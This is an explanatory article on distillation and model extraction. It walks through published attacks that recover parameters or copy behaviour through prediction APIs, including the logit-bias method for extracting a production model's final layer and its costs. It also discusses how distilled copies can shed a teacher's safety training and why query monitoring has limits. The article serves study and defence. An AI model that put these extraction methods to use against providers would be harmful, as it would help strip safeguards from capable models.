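# Should learned capabilities be made resistant to distillation and transfer?

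## What is distillation, and what would it mean to resist it?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and usual mathematical form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to save computation, since a small network takes less computation to run than a large one and can learn much of its skill.

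Outsiders can use this method too, since anyone who can send questions to a model can save the answers and train another model on them, whether or not the owner allows it. When the owner has forbidden it, this is called unauthorised distillation, and company reports also call it illicit, malicious or adversarial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three such campaigns. Companies that report attacks on their own models are interested parties, since they sell the capabilities being copied. Copying raises a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Developers use refusal training, filters and account rules to limit harmful use of a capable model, and a copy may have the capability without these safeguards. This is why some people propose making learned capabilities resistant to copying.

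### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, write this for a translation t of a source sentence s:

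p(t | s) = p(t₁ | s) × p(t₂ | s, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | s, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If a two-token answer has a first token with probability 0.6 and a second with probability 0.5, the model will produce that answer 30% of the time.

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts them so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model's weights stay on the owner's servers, and outsiders use the model by sending prompts and receiving text.

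### What a student learns from probabilities

Ordinary training gives a model only the right answer for each example. Hinton and colleagues observed that a trained network also assigns probabilities to the wrong answers, some far higher than others. For a photograph of a BMW, it might assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities reflect how the network generalises.

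The difficulty is that a good network is so confident that the ratios sit among tiny numbers, where they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature T to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores (logits, written z) into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the normal softmax. A higher T flattens the distribution. Suppose the teacher's logits for the BMW photograph are 10, 4 and 0:

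| Option | Logit | Right answer only | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.70 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.21 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

Suppose one student gives the three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, matching the teacher at T = 5, while another gives 0.70, 0.09 and 0.21, which ranks carrot above truck for a BMW. Training usually measures error by cross-entropy, the sum of −(target × log of the student's probability) over the options. If the target is only the right answer, both students have an error of −log 0.70, or about 0.36. If the targets are the teacher's soft probabilities, the first student's error is about 0.79 and the second's is about 0.90. Training therefore pushes the second student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which reflect that a BMW is more like a truck than a carrot.

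The full loss combines both signals:

L = (1 − α) · T² · S + α · H

Here S is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T, and H is the cross-entropy between the correct label and the student's probabilities at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on H. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets shrinking as 1/T². Without it, they would be about 400 times too weak at a temperature of 20. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

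On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors and a larger, heavily regularised one made 67. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the larger network's soft targets. In another experiment, the researchers removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. Someone who wants to keep a skill from spreading therefore can't rely on leaving it out of the student's training examples, at least when the student sees the teacher's probabilities.

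### Learning from text alone

Outsiders usually cannot see the teacher's next-token distributions, because closed models do not expose them (*Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, 2026). A copier then has only the teacher's text to train on, and researchers call this black-box distillation. At each position, the training target is 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for every other token, as in ordinary training.

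Sampled text eventually reveals the same information as the probabilities, but more slowly. If the BMW teacher sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it would answer "garbage truck" about once in 400 draws and "carrot" about once in 22,000. With enough draws, a copier could estimate the ratio between them, which one row of probabilities shows immediately. The AI company Thinking Machines explains in its post *On-Policy Distillation* that sampled sequences are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and that training on them pursues the same objective as training on the full distribution.

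In practice a copier may need far fewer samples than this suggests. Kim and Rush wanted a small translation model to match a large one over whole sentences, which in principle means summing over an exponential number of possible translations. Instead, they trained the student on one translation per sentence, the most probable one a search could find. In German-to-English translation, one such translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Yet for English to German, the student trained on the teacher's translations did better than one trained to match its word-by-word probabilities, and for Thai to English the two were about equal. So withholding probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

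Text is limited as teaching material because the student sees only situations that the teacher gets into. When the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no example of how to recover, and its errors compound. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose board positions a novice will rarely reach. Its remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher grades every token. This requires the log-probability that the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote, which the owner of the teacher's weights can always compute but an outsider usually cannot get.

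### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

Many current models write out their working before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines it as a sequence (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, a), where each s is an intermediate step and a is the final answer. For the product of 17 and 24, the trace might contain 340, then 68, then their sum, 408. These steps show a student the procedure, whereas a student given only the answer could reach it by any number of procedures, including memory.

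Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They model the teacher as an unknown rule that maps a string to its next token, applied T times (T now being the number of steps, not a temperature), with the last token as the answer. The learner must predict that last token on new questions. If it trains on answers alone, the number of examples it needs can grow with T at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class of rules. If it trains on whole chains, the number does not depend on T at all. For an error rate ε and a failure probability δ, it is at most

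(c / ε) · (log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

where c depends only on the class of rules. A thousand-step derivation then takes no more examples to learn from than a ten-step one. The theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is, and it assumes that the teacher's rule belongs to the class the learner searches.

*CoT Information* (2025) defines a related quantity, CoT information, as the extra ability to tell rival rules apart that a learner gains from seeing the steps. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace. In the usual analysis, the number of examples a learner needs grows as d/ε, where d describes the size of the class. With traces, it grows as d/I, where I is the CoT information at error ε. If ε is 0.01 and I is 0.1, the learner needs roughly a tenth as many examples. If the steps reveal little beyond the answer,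 I is close to ε and the learner needs almost as many examples as it would without traces.

Experiments in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) fit this picture, including the point that reasoning traces sometimes don't help. Jiang trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 responses from the larger Qwen3-14B. When the responses included worked steps, the student scored 67.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. When the steps were removed, it scored 31.4%, which was lower than before training, apparently because it had learned to skip its own working. Removing the steps did not lower its score on a programming benchmark (93.9% without them, 91.5% with them), which Jiang attributes to code already containing its own reasoning. These results come from one pair of models in the same family, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

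OpenAI has reported a similar result for a capability with more obvious dangers. When it trained student models on coding and defensive-security workflows, those given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting traces as a matter of cyber safety.

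The usefulness of a trace still depends on the student's ability. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which small models failed to absorb complex traces from much stronger teachers. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the teacher's rule, but a small network may be unable to, however many examples it gets. Even a student that learns the steps may not be able to continue past them. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) describes how models can get worse when they reason for more steps than they saw in training, a failure known as overthinking.

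### Four routes by which a skill spreads

Distillation needs nothing but outputs, and it produces a new model with its own weights and often a different design.

Parameter extraction also works through queries, but the attacker chooses them to calculate the numbers inside the model. Jiang cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues that recovered one layer of production language models this way. The terms "model extraction" and "model stealing" cover both parameter extraction and the copying of behaviour, even though a defence against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

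Theft of weights means taking the files themselves, by breaking into a server or with an insider's help. The thief then has an exact copy of the model. In contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who drew out hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

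Someone who retrains an open-weight model downloads weights that the developer has published, so this requires no intrusion. They may train the model further to adapt a skill to a new field, or to restore one that the developer tried to remove.

### Four things "resistant" can mean

People who call a model resistant to copying may have quite different properties in mind, and each property bears on different routes.

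| Sense of "resistant" | What the developer does | Routes it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Vets accounts, limits queries, secures servers | Distillation and parameter extraction (accounts and limits); theft (server security) |
| Outputs that teach little | Withholds, summarises or alters what the model returns | Distillation; parameter extraction where it relies on log-probabilities |
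| Evidence of copying | Puts a watermark, a statistical pattern that a later test can find, into the text | Distillation, after the fact |
| Weights that resist transfer | Trains the model so that its skills are hard to move or restore | Retraining of open weights, or of stolen ones |

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences against distillation into levels that match the first three rows. The last row is studied in separate lines of research. Non-transferable learning tries to train a model whose skill does not carry over to other domains, tasks or retrained versions. A model is tamper-resistant if retraining does not easily bring back a capability the developer has removed or blocked.

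Locking the weights, as in the last row, does not stop distillation, because a student never touches its teacher's weights. An open-weight model could withstand every attempt at retraining and still make an excellent teacher, since anyone running it can record its full probabilities. Likewise, the owner's filters and summaries offer no protection once the weights are out, because whoever has the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

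Resistance is also a matter of degree. Jiang measures it as the student's score under a defence divided by its score without one, so 1 means no protection. Stripping the steps from mathematical answers lowers the student's score from 67.8 to 31.4, a ratio of 0.46. That figure is for a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim of resistance means little until it specifies how many queries the copier can make, how many distinct prompts they have, and what the interface accepts and returns. An adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence, may do much better than the copier in the original test.

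### Copying the skill without the safeguards

The safety case for resisting distillation depends on the copier gaining a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, warns that distilled models can keep strong coding ability while having learned little, if any, of their teacher's safety training. Account rules and external filters are not part of the model, so training on its answers does not reproduce them. Refusals are part of the model's behaviour, but a copier who asks for thousands of solutions to programming problems will collect very few refusals. Stolen weights differ because they retain the refusal training, which the thief has to remove.

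A distilled model need not be unsafe, because its developer can add refusal training and filters, as any developer can. In February 2026, Anthropic's first account held that illicit copies were unlikely to retain safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that companies had in practice released such models without proportionally robust protection. That complaint concerns what companies do after copying a model, and it would apply equally to a company that reached the same capability through its own research.

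The companies don't object to distillation itself, either. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers, and the Frontier Model Forum also counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence permits it. Distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team in which on-policy distillation raised a student's score on a mathematics competition benchmark from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

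The dispute is therefore over who may copy a model's capabilities, and which ones. A defence in the outputs has trouble telling copiers from customers because, as Jiang observes, a single request from one can look exactly like a request from the other. The owner can still distil the model whatever defences it places on the public interface, because it has the weights and can read every probability and trace.

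## What can be taken from a model through its public interface?

Companies usually sell access to a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send inputs and receive outputs. Attackers have used these outputs to calculate all the parameters of some small models, but only one layer of a large language model. Distillation works on much larger models, but it doesn't produce an exact copy.

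### Solving for the parameters of a small model

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's machine-learning services. The services returned each answer with a confidence score, the probability that the model assigned to that answer.

One kind of target was a logistic regression. This model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the sum into a probability:

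f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

A copier who knows the input x and the score f(x) can undo the conversion:

log( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ) = w·x + β

This is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, namely the d weights and β. Each query supplies one such equation, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. Suppose d is 2 and the hidden values are w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5:

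| Input | Score returned | log(f / (1 − f)) | What the copier works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

On Amazon's service, 650 queries and 70 seconds were enough to copy a model that classified digits, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. Decision trees, which pass an input through a series of tests, can't be copied by solving equations like these. But the confidence score can help identify which path an input took through the tree, and Tramèr and colleagues used this to reconstruct two trees on BigML, one with 1,150 queries and the other with 4,013.

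One defence is to return the answer without the score. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when scores were withheld, but they could still match several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs. Random noise may add even less protection. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, in the setting it studies, noise that doesn't depend on the input raises the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

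### Doing the task well and giving the same answers

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. If the original labels 90 of 100 images correctly, a copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, while a copy that matches the original on every image, including the ten mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Someone who wants the skill needs accuracy, but fidelity matters more to someone who wants to practise attacks on the copy and then use them against the original.

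A copier that already has suitable data can reach high accuracy with few queries. On a set of house-number photographs, a student reached 95.8% accuracy after 250 queries, against 97.4% for its target. It also learned from the target's roughly 73,000 training images, without their labels. Querying the target helped less on a harder problem. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their student trained on about 1.3 million images, and the correct label was among its five best guesses 94.3% of the time. The same network scored 93.7% when trained on human labels, and the target scored 97.2%. The student still scored 94.2% when it was given only the target's top five probabilities for each image.

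High fidelity is harder to reach by training. The researchers trained the same student repeatedly on the same answers about pictures of clothing, and the resulting models agreed with one another on only 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the data raised agreement to just 93.7%, because the graphics processors still introduced small variations. The answers a student trains on therefore don't fully determine its responses to new inputs.

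To get a closer copy, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights directly. They attacked networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, such a network's output also follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, which creates a kink. The change in slope at the kink reveals the ratios between that unit's weights. Once the attacker has found every unit's weights, they can calculate the second layer with ordinary least squares. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the attack used about 1.2 million queries, or 12 per parameter, and the copy disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test images.

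### Copying a language classifier with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that someone can copy a text model without asking it realistic questions. Their targets were versions of BERT, a public language model, which they had trained further for particular tasks. The copier started from the same public BERT and sent the target either random sequences of words or text based on Wikipedia.

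| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia | Student, Wikipedia, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | not applicable |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed to train | 66.8 | 66.0 |

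The last column matters most to a provider that wants to hide its probabilities. When the target returned only its chosen label, the student lost less than one percentage point.

The students' scores overstate how much they took from the targets, though. Always giving the more common answer to the yes-or-no questions would score 62.1%, so a student that scored 66.8% had learned little. More importantly, the copier's BERT could already process English, and the target supplied only the particular task. Krishna and colleagues found that extraction was easier when the copier began with a pretrained model. Their students also matched the targets poorly on unrealistic inputs. On the passage task, the agreement score was 86.6 on real questions but 59.2 on new nonsensical questions like those used in training.

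### Recovering the last layer of a production model

Until 2024, nobody had shown how to calculate any precise part of a deployed large language model from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did so by using a fact about the model's last step. After processing a prompt p, a language model has a hidden vector g(p) containing h numbers, where h is the model's width. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

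z = W · g(p)

The matrix W has l rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and h columns, where h is the model's width. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the open-weight model LLaMA 7B, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so the output is a list of 32,000 numbers that can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two makes this visible. Suppose that

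W = [1, 0; 0, 1; 1, 1; 1, −1]

where semicolons separate the rows, and that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5). The copier sees neither W nor these vectors, only the logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The third column is twice the second minus the first, so it is not independent of them. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at two, which is the hidden width.

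In general, if Q is the table of logits and H is the table of hidden vectors, with one column per prompt, then Q = W · H. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and neither W nor H can have a rank above h, so Q's rank is at most h. If W and H both have rank h, as they nearly always do after enough varied prompts, Q has rank h too.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sudden drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

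The copier can also recover most of the information in W from the same table. In the toy example, the first two columns of logits equal W · G, where G = [2, 1; 1, 3] is the table of the first two hidden vectors. The copier knows this product but not G, so it has recovered W except for an unknown mixing of its columns. It cannot determine G from logits alone, because a model with the matrix W · G and hidden vectors adjusted to match would produce exactly the same outputs.

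### Getting the logits out

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits. Some returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer could add to chosen tokens' logits to make them more or less likely. Together, these two features were enough. The copier adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token R that was already the most likely. For each boosted token i, with y standing for the log-probabilities returned:

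zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Subtracting y_R cancels the normalising term that all the log-probabilities share. Each query gives four logits relative to R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, since the copier needs logits for only somewhat more than h tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

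| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For three of the models, the researchers estimated the cost of extracting W but did not extract it, to keep those weights secure.

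Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs for under $1,000 and saw the singular values drop between index 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the measured width.

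Finlayson and colleagues also showed that the attack reduces the number of calls needed to recover each later output in full. Once a copier has mapped the space in which a model's outputs lie, about h known logits determine all the others. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate that this cuts the calls per full output from 25,000 to about 800, which could help a copier who wants to distil from complete probabilities.

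### What providers closed

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and see log-probabilities together, so a provider could forbid the combination while still offering each feature separately. Hiding log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if logit bias remains, because the copier can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the model's top choice, and the bias needed reveals the gap between the logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

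Removing logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits. They also suggested disguising the model's width by adding small, random extra dimensions to the last layer, which made one 768-wide model look 1,024 wide.

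Log-probabilities have since become harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compares models released up to March 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic's Claude models have never offered them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and found that 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Libon and colleagues attribute the restrictions to the risk of extraction. The restrictions also affect auditors, who can use log-probabilities to detect when a provider has changed its model.

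A copier can still learn a lot from a short list of probabilities. If an API returns five that add up to 0.98, the copier lacks only the distribution of the remaining 0.02 over the rest of the vocabulary. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves that, when the log-probabilities are properly normalised, this hidden remainder determines how much uncertainty is left about the teacher's distribution. It also cautions that a student model whose probabilities are closer to the teacher's is not necessarily more skilled. Since students can also learn from text or labels alone, restricting log-probabilities makes the last layer harder to calculate but does little to stop distillation.

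### Why a whole frontier model remains out of reach

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it contains about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those layers are not linear and their contributions can't be separated with a rank argument.

The kink-finding method doesn't work on language models either. It relies on moving the input by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. It also assumes ReLU units and very precise outputs, whereas language models often use other activation functions, contain components such as attention that the method can't handle, and return rounded numbers. Extra layers make the attack harder even in a plain ReLU network, because the attacker must work out which layer produced each kink, and small errors in the first layer grow in the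 next. Adi Shamir and others later found a polynomial-time attack on deep ReLU networks, which Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* calls "much more theoretical than practical". If some future method worked on a language model but still needed 12 queries per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 1.2 trillion queries.

Some networks cannot be copied exactly with a practical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small ones that output zero for almost every input, so an attacker has to search an exponentially large space to find the rare inputs that produce a different output. These networks are a worst case, and trained networks may be easier to copy.

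Copying only a model's behaviour looks more feasible. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extend the rank idea from single tokens to whole passages. They consider a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and columns for its possible continuations. For real language models, a low-rank table approximates this table fairly well. They prove that if the approximation is good enough, an algorithm with access to logits can learn to generate nearly the same text in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A simplified version of the algorithm, given access to the very small model TinyStories-8M, learned to produce readable sentences.

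The theorem doesn't yet provide a practical way to copy a large model. It requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank d increases, but Golowich and colleagues found that it fell only as about 1/d^0.1 in a model with a billion parameters. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times larger. The algorithm also needs logits, which providers now tend to withhold. Copying a model from sampled text alone is probably intractable in the worst case, because even a model of rank two can encode a puzzle called noisy parity. The solver must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits, given random strings that are each labelled with whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Linear algebra solves the puzzle easily if every label is correct, but nobody knows an efficient method when some labels are wrong, as they are in noisy parity.

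This worst case doesn't protect an ordinary language model from distillation. A student model can learn to write good code without reproducing every probability its teacher assigns, and it would lose little by failing to learn a puzzle hidden in the teacher.

### The limits of watching queries

Providers can also look for signs of extraction in the queries they receive. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as traffic monitoring, because each query may look plausible on its own while the evidence builds up over many of them. Providers also need to know whether any such detector can guarantee protection.

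*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) examines defences that try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. In the paper's terms, such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Karchmer proved that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient observational defence that meets even a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

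The proof assumes that the Learning Parity with Noise problem is hard even for algorithms that run in subexponential time. Under this assumption, a copier can prepare queries that look ordinary to any efficient observer but contain a hidden structure that lets the copier reconstruct the model from the answers. The copier can choose all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the defence works.

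The result rules out a general guarantee, but detectors may still be useful. A detector is sound only if it stops every efficient attacker, so an unsound one can still catch most real copiers, who may not disguise their queries so carefully. A polynomial number of queries may also exceed what a provider allows one customer. The theorem doesn't cover defences that change the answers or check customers' identities. It also doesn't show that anyone can secretly extract a large language model, which is very different from a small decision tree.

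Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors, so any new one would have to improve on them to be robust. Detectors may still work better against parameter extraction than against distillation, because recovering W takes millions of unusual requests with artificial biases, while a distiller's requests can look like any customer's.

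## How much capability has distillation moved between models?

Controlled experiments show that distillation can give a small model most of a larger one's skill at mathematics, provided the training text contains the reasoning. AI companies have since reported copying on a much larger scale. It is less clear how much this improved the resulting models, since the accused companies don't publish their training data and had other ways to improve them.

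### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups trained open models on its answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned (further trained) open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

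On benchmarks of factual knowledge and programming, however, where answers are either right or wrong, the students closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, and more imitation data didn't fix this. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, but they often made false statements, which raters in a hurry tended to miss. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

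Imitation did work when the same researchers trained student models on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling those in a single factual benchmark. The models improved substantially on that benchmark. So in 2023 imitation could already transfer a narrow skill, but not ChatGPT's general ability.

### Distilling DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. R1 learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares this method with distillation.

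DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, including roughly 600,000 reasoning problems with worked solutions, and filtered out wrong answers. It then fine-tuned several smaller open models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For comparison, it trained a Qwen model of the same size directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table shows the results, along with scores for smaller students from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. AIME is a mathematics competition with harder problems than MATH-500, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

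| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 32-billion model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 7-billion student, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained by distillation scored 25.6 percentage points higher on AIME than one of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter student also beat the directly trained 32-billion-parameter model on both mathematics tests, but not on the science questions. Smaller students fell further short of the teacher, especially on the hardest problems.

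The experiment doesn't show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because the teacher first had to acquire the skill. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its large base model without first giving it worked solutions, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Reinforcement learning created the skill in a large model, and distillation then moved it into small ones using little compute. DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond the teacher might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

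### Why the later students learned more

The two experiments differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. Most obviously, the R1 students trained on full reasoning traces, whereas most of ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave a conclusion with a short explanation. DeepSeek could also discard traces that ended in a wrong answer, which is easy in mathematics but hard in open conversation.

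The R1 distillation dataset was also larger. By Epoch AI's estimate, it had around 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Before distillation, Qwen2.5 had also been trained on far more mathematics than the open models of early 2023, so the traces may have taught it to use mathematics it had already learned.

How much capability distillation appears to transfer also depends on what is tested. Someone can learn a method from worked solutions and apply it to a new problem, but can't deduce new facts from a list of old ones. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that the largest failures came where a student model needed facts it didn't have. Later models show the same weakness to some extent. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. The 2023 result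 is therefore out of date on reasoning, but it is still a useful warning about gaps in knowledge and about judging a copy by how its answers sound.

### The campaigns that Anthropic has reported

These experiments used teachers that the researchers owned or could query openly. The evidence about unauthorised distillation comes mainly from the teachers' owners, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic gave much larger numbers and accused more companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

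| Company | February report | September report | Period for the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
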